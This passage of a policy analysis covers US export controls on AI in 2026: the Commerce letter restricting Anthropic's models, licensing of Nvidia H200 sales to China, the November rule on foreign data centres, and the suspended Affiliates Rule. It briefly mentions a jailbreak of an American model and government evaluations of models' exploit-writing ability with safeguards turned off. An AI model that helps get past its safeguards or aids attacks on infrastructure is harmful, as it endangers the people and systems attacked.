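Commerce might have had a better case if its letter had covered the models' answers. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog notes that each answer plainly reaches the user, so an answer containing controlled technology could be a release of that technology. But the letter covered the models as a whole, and BIS has said that the mere possibility of access to technology is not a release. The essay also considers whether Commerce could have given the models their own entry on the Control List. That would have settled what was controlled, but a licence would still have been required only for an export, and a customer in Toronto would still not have received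 the model.

The case is somewhat stronger for Anthropic's foreign engineers than for its customers. Staff who work on a model may see unpublished source code and technical details, while customers mostly just type questions into the finished product. The deemed-export rule has always covered showing such code and details to a foreign person.

Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR, but the bill had not become law by November. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power now. The bill alone doesn't prove that, because legislators sometimes write laws to confirm a power an agency already has. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says BIS itself had lobbied for the change, which makes it awkward for the government to argue that it already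 had the power.

Anthropic did not challenge the letter in court, presumably because obeying a doubtful order was safer for a company that risked criminal penalties and was preparing to sell shares to the public. One of its customers, the legal technology company Legion, sued in June because its Canadian staff had lost access. Legion argued, among other things, that the letter exceeded the government's statutory authority. Challengers have few other arguments available, since the Export Control Reform Act exempts most licensing decisions from the ordinary procedures for rule-making and judicial review. The government withdrew the order on 30 June, which may have left the court with little to decide.

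### Speed and its costs

The letter's main advantage was speed. Commerce acted three days after the models' release and had both offline within hours. It then changed the terms twice in less than three weeks. BIS took 18 months just to delete the 2025 weights rule. If a new model really could give a foreign military a way into power grids or banks, the attackers would already have what they needed by the time a rule had gone through months of consultation.

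A model like Mythos also has capabilities worth protecting. In July 2026 British and American government evaluators tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in a browser component. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious kind of success, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of the 41. The evaluators had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so the comparison is more relevant to Mythos than to Fable. It suggests that in the summer of 2026 Chinese military hackers would have gained a lot from unrestricted access to the best American models, even though the jailbreak in the Amazon report gave them nothing new.

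Because the letters were private, nobody else could tell what the rule was. The public knows their terms mainly because reporters saw copies. Other developers did not learn which capabilities would trigger such an order or what evidence Commerce would need, and some of them had models that could reproduce the behaviour in question. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

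Secrecy also gives the government bargaining power. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But when a congressman asked Kessler what would make the next company cooperate, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked the government picking the customers.

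Allied governments and companies lost access without warning. At the G7 summit that month, President Macron told Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, it would harm American AI companies as well as the economies that relied on them. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to American models is now a privilege that Washington can revoke without regard to alliances. They recommend that other countries negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models in reserve. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. In mid-2026, Chinese models already handled about 61 percent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a large service that directs requests to different models. Price probably explains most of that share. The letter gave customers another reason to switch to Chinese models, but there is no evidence yet that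 it caused many to do so.

Commerce could keep much of the speed of its letters without the secrecy. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS use 0Y521, a holding category on the Control List for items it has not yet classified permanently. BIS would publish the technical characteristics that concerned it, and the control would apply to every developer whose model had them. Defining those characteristics would be difficult, since a test for hacking ability can become outdated within months, but BIS would need similar definitions internally to apply its letters consistently.

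### What now controls a closed model bound for China

Since 19 November 2026 no entry on the Control List has covered the weights of AI models as such, though unpublished American weights are still subject to the EAR. Under the 2025 rule, an American developer would have needed a licence to send a copy of its best closed model to a private software company in Shanghai, and almost certainly could not have got one. Now, unless some other entry applies, the weights are probably EAR99, and the developer would need a licence only if the buyer or the intended use required one.

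The developer would need a licence if the company receiving the model were on the Entity List, as Zhipu is, or if the developer knew that the model was for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The broader rule on Chinese military end users applies only to listed items, so it might not cover EAR99 weights even if the buyer were an ordinary PLA unit. The State Department's controls could fill that gap if the model or the developer's help were specifically for weapons. The extension of the military end-user rule that BIS proposed in 2024 would have closed the gap more fully.

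A Chinese company that only uses the model over the internet generally needs no licence under the published BIS opinions, and Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models to ByteDance depend on that reading. The November chip rule may restrict some of these sales indirectly. According to Holland & Knight, BIS counts a foreign data centre's computing power towards the rule's limit when the centre's customer supplies AI models to a company based in China.

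Commerce can also send any developer a letter like Anthropic's. It has not publicly explained how the June letter fits with its earlier opinions on remote access, so a company selling hosted models to China cannot be sure its next contract is lawful without a licence. The weights themselves are safer, mainly because developers guard their most valuable property, though no current rule specific to model weights requires them to.

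## Computing power: licensed chip sales and rented data centres

Chinese AI developers have two lawful ways to get computing power from American chips. They can buy chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, if BIS grants a licence and the Chinese government allows the import. They can also rent chips, including more powerful ones, in data centres outside China. Renting has probably given them more computing power so far, because Beijing has let in few H200s. In November 2026 BIS began requiring licences for chips bound for foreign data centres that do a lot of work for Chinese companies.

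### The January 2026 rule on H200 sales

BIS measures a chip's power by its total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 calculates as fast as the older H100 but has faster memory. Each does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 1,979 × 8, or 15,832.

The Bureau of Industry and Security used to review applications to send such chips to China with a presumption of denial. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed this on 15 January to case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, does not. According to Mathur's *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to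 China despite US approval* (2026), Nvidia asked to sell chips from the B200's generation, Blackwell, to China, but the Trump administration did not approve the request.

The rule caps the total processing power of each product sold to China and Macau at half of what American customers have received for use in the United States since the product went on sale. If they had received a million H200s, China and Macau could get 500,000. A chip that has sold well in America for years therefore starts with a large allowance. The exporter must also certify that Chinese orders will not delay American ones or take factory capacity from them.

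The more lenient policy covers only exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to pass through the United States on their way to China. The US government charges a 25 percent tariff when the chips enter the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment before it goes on to China.

Licence applications for Chinese companies' facilities in other countries still face a presumption of denial. On paper, Tencent therefore has a better chance of a licence for H200s in Shenzhen than for the same chips in its own data centre in Malaysia.

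### Checking a civilian buyer's promise

The laboratory can confirm that a chip is no faster than the exporter claims, but there is no equivalent test for the buyer. The exporter must certify that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, that no party to the sale is on the Entity List, and that no such user will get remote access. It supports this certification by sending BIS information that comes mostly from the buyer: a description of the buyer's security and customer screening, and a list of intended remote users from China and several other restricted countries.

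BIS promises to check the certifications routinely, by whatever methods it considers appropriate, but it has few good methods inside China. According to a House letter quoted by the House Select Committee on the CCP, inspectors checking on American chipmaking tools there need advance permission from the authorities, may wait weeks or months for it, and have Chinese security staff with them throughout. Visits to data centres would presumably be similar. An inspector could count the servers but would have to rely on the operator's own records to learn who had used them.

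Even an honest data-centre operator could miss a military customer. A small company in Hangzhou could, for example, rent 40 chips from Alibaba to train an image-recognition system and sell the system to a PLA unit a year later. Alibaba could have screened the company against every US blacklist and found nothing, because most private companies that win the PLA's AI contracts are not on one. A blacklisted university bought H200s in October 2026. Either someone broke a promise made under the rule, or the chips reached the university by another route.

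The rule also restricts the transfer of models trained on the licensed chips. If the buyer runs a cloud business, neither it nor its rental customers may transfer the weights to anyone the licence does not name, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would prevent Alibaba from publishing a Qwen model trained on licensed H200s, because the PLA could then download it. But the rule doesn't mention published models, and a laboratory that used its own H200s and rented none out would apparently be free to publish.

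### Deliveries so far

The United States approved sales of Nvidia H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in July. The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company could buy up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China.

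By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. These figures come from Reuters' sources, as reported in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so under that law the chips waiting there are already in China.

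Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2 percent of its data-centre revenue. The figure covers the whole Hopper generation, not just the H200. It is too low to include the stockpile of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, which would then have cost only $4,000 each, when an H200 normally costs tens of thousands. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said without explanation that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China.

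For military purposes, 10,000 chips per company is still a lot. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips with the same calculating speed.

### Renting before the November rule

BIS's opinions on cloud computing had treated renting out computing power as a service outside the EAR. In October 2023, BIS began to require a licence for advanced chips sent to other countries "for an entity" based in China, but did not say whether this covered chips the entity would only rent. Exporters mostly assumed it did not, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

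Alibaba reportedly trained its newest Qwen models in data centres in Southeast Asia. According to the House committee, ByteDance's arrangement with Aolani Cloud involved about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. Those chips have as much processing power as about 82,000 H100s. International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026) described companies scrambling for more capacity in early November as they anticipated new American restrictions.

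### The 12,000,000 threshold

The new rule took effect on 19 November. Unusually, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. WilmerHale sees this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it.

An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. (The rule treats companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo in the same way.) Aggregate TPP is the sum for all the chips involved. For the H100, the threshold works out at

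12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96,

so 757 chips are below it and 758 are just above. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives equivalents for other hardware.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

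ByteDance's 36,000 B200s in Malaysia come to about 1.3 billion TPP, more than 100 times the threshold.

The same rule abolished most of the chip provisions of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. These provisions would have required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere, with exceptions for allied companies, approved data centres and small orders. A customer could have received up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, under the small-order exception. The new threshold is less than half of that, but it counts only computing power provided to companies from embargoed countries, so a French bank can buy any number of chips for its own use.

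### Which customers and data centres count

BIS adds up the access that all covered companies have at a data centre, so ten Chinese start-ups renting 80 H100s each would together put an operator over the limit. BIS also combines "linked" data centres, those that pool work over a network, so an operator could not avoid the limit by dividing ByteDance's chips among three connected buildings. But if a Chinese company rented 700 H100s from each of three unconnected operators, each operator would apparently stay under the limit.

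A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, so ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary counts. Chip sellers must obtain evidence of how the data centre screens its customers, including for indirect Chinese ownership or control. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough evidence, BIS will presume that the seller knew of the prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. This reverses the usual position under the knowledge tests, where a seller that finds no sign of a problem can generally go ahead.

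The licence requirement also applies to data centres that already have the chips. If an operator in Thailand takes on a large Chinese customer, BIS regards the new use as an in-country transfer, for which the operator needs a licence. Operators that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

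BIS exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content, if the exporter reports the arrangement. TikTok's video recommendations are an example. The exemption excludes any system that generates text, images or software, or that incorporates a model that does. The exemption will be hard to enforce, because the same chips can rank videos and train language models, and an operator may not be able to see which job its customer is running.

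A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, whatever their use, because BIS considers diversion to China more likely there. Recipients with an American parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight also lists a requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved organisations. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) says BIS may penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions.

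### Hosted models

The limit also covers computing power that a data centre's customer uses to train AI models for a Chinese company or to supply them to one. It clearly applies to a European start-up that rents chips in Malaysia and sells a Chinese company access to its model. It is less certain to apply to Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models to ByteDance, because Microsoft owns its data centres and so is not a data centre's customer. BIS could still argue that Microsoft provides computing power to ByteDance by running a model for it.

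If that argument is right, a large commercial deal could exceed the threshold. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, 758 H100s cost about $20 million a year to rent, and the deal that Microsoft was reportedly negotiating with ByteDance in November was worth $500 million. It is unclear whether BIS would count all the chips that run a model or only the share that serves Chinese users. In either case, the licence would be for Microsoft's chips, and ByteDance's use of the model would not itself become an export.

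Microsoft could also serve ByteDance from the United States. The rule applies only to foreign data centres, because a chip installed in the United States is not exported. Chinese companies can also rent chips directly from American data centres. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that the sponsors of a bill called the Cloud Security Act complained about this in June, but the bill would only allow cloud companies to report suspected misuse, not require them to.

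### What stays below the threshold

The amount that a Chinese company can rent without triggering the rule is still useful. On 757 H100s, the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek needed to train V3 would take

2,788,000 ÷ 757 ≈ 3,683 hours,

or about five months instead of 57 days. That would be too slow for a company competing at the frontier, but a defence contractor could manage with it.

Adapting or running a finished model takes much less computing power. A PLA contractor that rented a single eight-chip server in Malaysia would use about 1 percent of the threshold. The military end-user rule might apply if the seller knew it was shipping the chips partly for such a customer, but a seller would rarely know this about one small account. The January rule is stricter on this point because it bars military users from remotely accessing licensed H200s, however few chips they use. The November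 rule does not set a lower threshold for military customers, so it is better suited to slowing the large laboratories whose models the PLA adopts than to stopping the PLA itself.

### The dispute over legal authority

The Export Control Reform Act lets BIS regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items. Renting out a chip is none of these under BIS's own earlier reasoning, so WilmerHale questions whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule.

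The requirement on new shipments looks fairly safe legally because, unlike in the Anthropic case, someone exports an item, and BIS has long made licences depend on how the recipient will use it. An existing operator that takes on a large Chinese customer is a harder case, but BIS's definition of an in-country transfer includes a change of end use.

The 90-day requirement is the weakest part. It applies even to operators that had all their chips and Chinese customers before the rule, so there may be no export, transfer or new use to license. WilmerHale points out that BIS did not identify the prohibition that such a licence would lift, or define "significant" computing power. The threat of future restrictions may still get operators to comply, because those that want Nvidia's next chips have a strong reason to avoid being cut off.

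BIS's most contentious claim is that the 2023 phrase "for an entity" has always covered chips in a data centre where a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. It urges companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. This test can apply where the new threshold doesn't. If a data centre with 1,000 H100s rents 600 to a Chinese company, the rental is below the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP but exceeds half of the centre's computing power. If a centre with 100,000 H100s rents out 1,000, the rental is above the threshold but is only 1% of the centre's computing power.

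Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable, and National Law Review ridicules them as retroactive. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) says that before November, US controls did not bar data centres from renting to customers in restricted countries. The phrase itself can be read the way BIS reads it, but BIS left its opinions on cloud computing in place for years without mentioning this exception, and companies had good reason to rely on them. Nvidia has adopted the stricter reading for new business and will no longer sell to buyers that rent more than half of their AI chips to Chinese companies, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*.

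The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of the argument by giving BIS explicit authority. The House has passed it, but it will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January. Three other bills, none of them yet law, have better prospects. Eastland reported on 4 December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, that leaders of both chambers had agreed to attach the AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would tighten oversight of sales of chips such as the H200, the Chip Security Act aims to make chips traceable after they leave the United States, and the Match Act concerns chipmaking equipment.

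### Whether chip controls slow the PLA

The argument for controls begins with China's shortage of good chips. In April 2026 the House committee reported that SMIC, China's main chipmaker, was not yet producing advanced processors in volume, and that the country's leading memory maker was not yet mass-producing the stacked memory that AI chips need. American officials had estimated that Huawei could make at most about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. Huawei's best chip was roughly equal to the H100, which Nvidia had announced in 2022. Huawei had also depended on foreign factories. TSMC made nearly three million components for a Chinese design firm that passed them on to Huawei.

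If Chinese laboratories have less computing power, they can train fewer and weaker models, and the PLA will have weaker models to adapt. The PLA's requests for Nvidia chips also suggest that Chinese chips do not meet all its needs. But the committee's evidence is about China's AI industry, and the effect on the armed forces is inferred from it. One good model can serve many military users, and training it takes only a small part of a country's computing power. Controls are therefore more likely to limit how many systems the PLA can develop and run at once than to deny it a capable model.

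Critics argue that controls push China to replace American chips sooner. *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Sun, 2026) argues that when foreign chips become scarce, companies rely more on domestic ones, which the state subsidises, and so become more dependent on the state. In one Beijing development zone, the authorities refund 40 percent of a company's computing costs if it uses Chinese chips and 30 percent if it does not. A company there pays 60 percent of a domestic bill or 70 percent of a foreign one, so domestic chips are cheaper if their pre-refund cost for the same work is less than about 17 percent higher. The larger refund would not make up for a much slower chip, but it could decide the choice when the costs are similar.

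Sun also quotes Kyle Chan, who told the House committee in April that the controls had prompted a "whole-of-nation effort" to build a domestic supply chain. But Sun accepts that the controls have raised China's costs and slowed some transfers. Sun also says the cycle continues only while domestic chips are good enough to train competitive models. If those chips fell too far behind American ones, depending on them would lead to failure.

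Chinese policy also weakens the claim that controls are the main cause. Beijing set out its goal of technological self-reliance in 2015 and its national AI strategy in 2017, years before the chip controls of 2022. The controls may have made these plans more urgent, but lifting them would not necessarily remove that urgency. Beijing blocked most H200 imports when Washington allowed their sale.

China's limits on imports of Nvidia's chips also complicate the case for selling them. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said in January that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia had argued that staying out of China would help its Chinese competitors. Beijing seems to agree, and is keeping most of Nvidia's chips out to protect those competitors. It has admitted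 some, and a senior figure in China's semiconductor industry said the purpose of importing was "to catch up better". If China intends to replace American chips regardless of US policy, licensed sales mainly affect how well its companies, and the military users of their models, can do until it succeeds.

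## Blacklisted owners and unlisted subsidiaries: the suspended Affiliates Rule

The controls on the most powerful chips apply to every buyer in China. For most other American goods, software and technology, a Chinese company's access depends largely on whether BIS has put it on the Entity List. A listing has traditionally applied only to the listed company, so its separately incorporated subsidiaries could still buy. In September 2025 BIS closed this gap with the Affiliates Rule, which extended restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed ones. Six weeks later it suspended the rule as part of a trade truce with China. The suspension now runs to 10 January 2027.

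### How a listing works

BIS created the Entity List in 1997 to deal with nuclear proliferation and later widened it to cover other threats to US security and foreign policy. According to the Federal Register (2025), to list an organisation, officials need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that it has taken part in activities that pose such threats or that there is a significant risk it will. This is a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

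A committee from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides which organisations are on the list. It can add one by majority vote but remove one only by unanimous vote, so a single department can block a removal.

Each entry specifies which items need a licence and how BIS will judge applications. A strict entry covers everything subject to the EAR, including office printers, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. A milder one covers only items on the Commerce Control List, and BIS reviews applications case by case. Some entries also cover certain foreign-made products that depend on American technology.

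A listed AI company can still hire whom it likes and sell its own products to Americans. It can also use published research and open-weight models, receive most kinds of advice and, under BIS's published opinions, use American models remotely. The listing mainly adds ordinary servers, software and technical data to the items that already need a licence, and makes a chip licence harder to get.

Zhipu was already on the Entity List when it released GLM-5.2, one of the best open-weight models of mid-2026. The listing may still have had an effect, because Zhipu might have built a better model with unrestricted access to American hardware.

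### Three lists with different effects

The Entity List is easy to confuse with two others that also name Chinese companies.

| List | Agency | Main effect on a listed AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | BIS | Suppliers need a licence for the items its entry covers, sometimes everything subject to the EAR |
| Military End-User List | BIS | Suppliers need a licence for a narrower set of items, including many commercial chips and computers |
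| Section 1260H list | Pentagon | The Pentagon may not contract with it; exports to it need no additional licence |

The Military End-User List names some, but not all, of the buyers to which the military end-user rule applies.

The law behind the Section 1260H list requires the Pentagon to name, at least once a year until the end of 2030, "Chinese military companies" that operate directly or indirectly in the United States. The list includes companies that the Chinese military controls and others that the Pentagon believes contribute to China's defence industry. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) describes the list's effect as mainly reputational at first. Congress has since used the list to restrict Pentagon purchasing, contractors' choice of lobbyists and federal spending on biotechnology. From 30 June 2027 the Pentagon will also be unable to buy listed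 companies' products through third parties.

### Alibaba and Baidu on the Pentagon's list

On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to the Section 1260H list, which then had 188 entries. The listing did not require American companies to get a new licence to sell either of them ordinary servers. The Pentagon now calls Alibaba a military company, but the Commerce Department has cleared it to buy H200 chips, which exporters may not sell for military use.

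These decisions can both be lawful because they apply different definitions. The Pentagon can find that a company contributes to China's defence industry even if the company is not a military end user under the EAR. But Holland & Knight (2026) warn that a Section 1260H listing creates risks under the military end-user rule, presumably because a supplier can no longer say it had no warning. They also say a listing makes a company more likely to be added to a Treasury list that restricts American investors.

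The Pentagon's stated evidence against Alibaba is thin. According to AP's *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (2026), the Pentagon cites affiliations with the state body that supervises government-owned companies and with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Alibaba denies any relationship with the state body and says it must follow the ministry's rules like every company in China, including American ones. "A regulator is not an affiliate," Alibaba argues in its lawsuit. That is a good reply about the ministry, since treating regulation as affiliation would make almost any Chinese technology company a military one.

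In November 2025, the Financial Times reported on a White House memo that contained a more serious allegation. According to Asia Times, the memo accused Alibaba of giving customer data, AI services and information about unpatched software flaws to the PLA. Alibaba rejected this, and outsiders cannot check the intelligence behind it.

In October a judge temporarily barred the government from denying Pentagon contracts to companies for sharing lobbyists with Alibaba. Reuters' *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* notes that Alibaba remains on the Pentagon's blacklist while its case continues. The phone maker Xiaomi and the chip-equipment maker AMEC came off the list after suing, according to Hindustan Times' *Alibaba sues the US, seeking removal from Pentagon's blacklist*, but the drone maker DJI lost its suit and has appealed.

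### The subsidiary gap

While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, BIS applies the "legally distinct" standard. A branch of a listed company in the same country shares the company's restrictions because they are legally one organisation, but a separately incorporated subsidiary does not, even if the listed company wholly owns it. Before the Affiliates Rule, a listed Chinese company's sales office in Malaysia could also buy goods free of those restrictions, unless BIS had listed the office too or there was information that the goods were for the company in China.

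Registering a new company is quick, but BIS needs a committee vote and a published notice to list it. Some companies have formed affiliates to trade without using a listed name, according to Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). The existing rules still apply to an exporter that knows a subsidiary will pass the goods to its listed parent. But a subsidiary may buy for itself, and a supplier that sees no sign of the parent's involvement has little reason to refuse the sale.

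### How the ownership test works

The Affiliates Rule took effect on 29 September 2025. It covers any foreign company in which listed parties own at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly, alone or together. BIS took the threshold from the Treasury's financial sanctions and applied it to the Entity List, the Military End-User List and some sanctioned parties. BIS did not apply the threshold to the Section 1260H list, which it does not run.

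National Law Review gives the example of two listed companies with stakes of 30 and 20 percent. Suppose they have invested in a robotics start-up in Shenzhen, and its founders own the rest. The listed stakes add up to

30% + 20% = 50%,

so the rule would cover the start-up, although neither investor has a majority. An American supplier would need whatever licence the stricter of the two investors' entries requires. If one investor sold a single percentage point to an unlisted fund, the total would fall to 49 percent and the automatic restriction would end.

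Coverage also passes down a chain of companies. If the start-up owns half of a software company in Singapore, the rule covers that company too, although the listed investors' combined economic share in it is only

50% × 50% = 25%.

This happens because BIS treats a covered company as if it were itself listed and does not multiply the ownership stakes together. If a listed company instead owns 49 percent of a holding company that owns all of the Singapore firm, neither the holding company nor the Singapore firm is covered, even though the listed company's economic share is almost twice as large.

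The rule counts ownership but not other forms of control. It would not automatically cover the start-up if a listed company owned 40 percent of it, appointed most of its directors and had a contractual right to use its software first. BIS does, however, treat a significant minority stake or shared directors as a warning sign that the exporter should investigate. Similarly, iFlytek Digital has close ties to the listed company iFlytek, but the rule would cover it only if iFlytek and other listed parties owned enough of it.

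Restrictions also pass only from owner to subsidiary. In November 2026 BIS put a Singapore unit of Alibaba on the Entity List but not Alibaba itself. Even with the Affiliates Rule in force, that listing would not restrict sales to the parent company in Hangzhou or to its other subsidiaries. The rule does not cover subsidiaries in the United States, whoever owns them.

### Automatic coverage and the cost of tracing owners

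BIS concluded in 2025 that the old standard did not adequately protect national security. It had been issuing new rules to list affiliates one at a time, and listed companies could always create more. Automatic coverage applies to a new subsidiary from its first day, even if US officials don't know it exists.

BIS added Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics to the Entity List on 16 September 2025. According to FDD's *Commerce Department Targets Chinese Firms Engaged in Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), the company had allegedly developed high-performance AI chips for the Chinese military and sent components to Russian defence contractors. On 29 September, the Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions to any foreign company that Fudan at least half owned, even if BIS had not named it. When BIS suspended the rule in November, the restrictions no longer applied to unnamed subsidiaries.

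The main objection to the rule is that exporters would have to find out who owns their customers. Checking a customer's name against the US government's combined screening list would not be enough, because the list would no longer be complete. Ownership records are often hard to obtain, particularly for private companies. An exporter that knew of a listed owner but could not establish the size of its stake would have to resolve the doubt, get a licence or find an exception that applies. Liability is also strict, so an exporter could break the rule without knowing about the listed owner, although BIS considers knowledge when it sets the penalty.

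BIS's figures greatly understate this work. The agency estimated in its Federal Register suspension notice that a year without the rule would mean 245 fewer licence applications. At an estimated 29.7 minutes each, that would save all exporters combined only about 121 hours. The figures exclude most of the work, which is checking customers that turn out not to need a licence.

BIS replied that American companies already trace owners to comply with the Treasury's similar rule. That experience helps large exporters that pay for ownership databases more than it helps a small supplier of laboratory equipment. Still, a supplier can ask a customer for its shareholder register and refuse to sell without one, while BIS would have to find every subsidiary itself without the rule, so automatic coverage is reasonable for sensitive goods. Strict liability is harder to defend when the customer has hidden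 its owner or the item is an ordinary printer.

### The truce and the suspension

China announced new restrictions on exports of rare earths and permanent magnets on 9 October 2025, ten days after the Affiliates Rule took effect. Rare earths are metals that makers of weapons, cars and chips need, and China dominates their supply. Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* describes how each side agreed to suspend its measure after President Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea at the end of the month. According to ArentFox Schiff, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the American suspension in a television interview before BIS had issued anything.

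On 10 November, BIS suspended the rule for a year in a notice that also provides for its automatic return. In September 2026, Bessent said the United States and China would extend their trade truce to 10 January 2027. He added that China had not fully met its commitments and that Washington wanted to see whether it would do better, according to Yeni Safak's *US and China extend bilateral trade truce through Jan. 10*.

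BIS extended the suspension through January 10, 2027 without giving a substantive reason, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes. China's Commerce Ministry extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations for two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Unless BIS acts again, the Affiliates Rule will take effect again in January.

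Exporters must still investigate warning signs, but it is unclear whether they must also establish the size of a listed owner's stake. Crowell & Moring advise that this duty still applies. However, BIS suspended the rule's changes to part 732 of the regulations, which contained the guidance on it.

The United States suspended a rule it had called necessary in return for relief from restrictions that China had announced only weeks earlier. The exchange can be defended on security grounds, since a shortage of rare earths would also harm American defence production, but Beijing could reasonably conclude that it can win relief from American restrictions by imposing new ones of its own. Listed companies have had 14 months to buy through subsidiaries, and the suspension's published end date gives them time to stock up or reduce their stakes to 49 percent. Careful exporters are spending money to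 prepare for a rule that may never return, while others have so far saved money by doing nothing.

### Companies waiting to be listed

The truce also seems to have slowed additions to the Entity List. BIS published none between October 2025 and June 2026, the longest gap in more than a decade, according to a trade specialist quoted in Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek*. Reuters' sources attributed the gap to Jeffrey Kessler's wish to avoid tensions with Beijing, and BIS did not directly explain it. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, said trade policy was "overshadowing the use of a critical national security tool".

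DeepSeek is the best-known company affected. By early December 2026, its listing had been approved but not published for at least 11 months. More than 100 other listings were pending in June. Delay may matter more for obscure companies, because American suppliers may know nothing about a small company that sells robot dogs to the PLA until its name appears on the list. Most have already heard of the accusations against DeepSeek.

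Diplomacy has affected the Pentagon's list too. The Pentagon announced an update on 13 February 2026 and withdrew it almost at once. In June it issued a nearly identical update that kept the memory-chip makers YMTC and CXMT on the list (DLA Piper, 2026). Two weeks later China imposed export controls on 10 American companies, including USA Rare Earth, and barred government purchases of products from 46 organisations. Mondaq's *China Imposes Export Control And Government Procurement Restrictions On Designated U.S. Companies* says China was probably responding to the Pentagon's update, but describes the response as narrow because it mostly targeted defence companies that already did little business with China.

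The truce has not stopped every new American control. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reported that the November rule on foreign data centres came out just as Trump was leaving to meet Xi. BIS also listed seven companies that month, but they were in Singapore and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. If the Affiliates Rule returns in January, it will extend only the listings that BIS has published. DeepSeek is not among them, so the rule will not restrict its subsidiaries.

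## American investment in Chinese AI: from thresholds to a proposed ban

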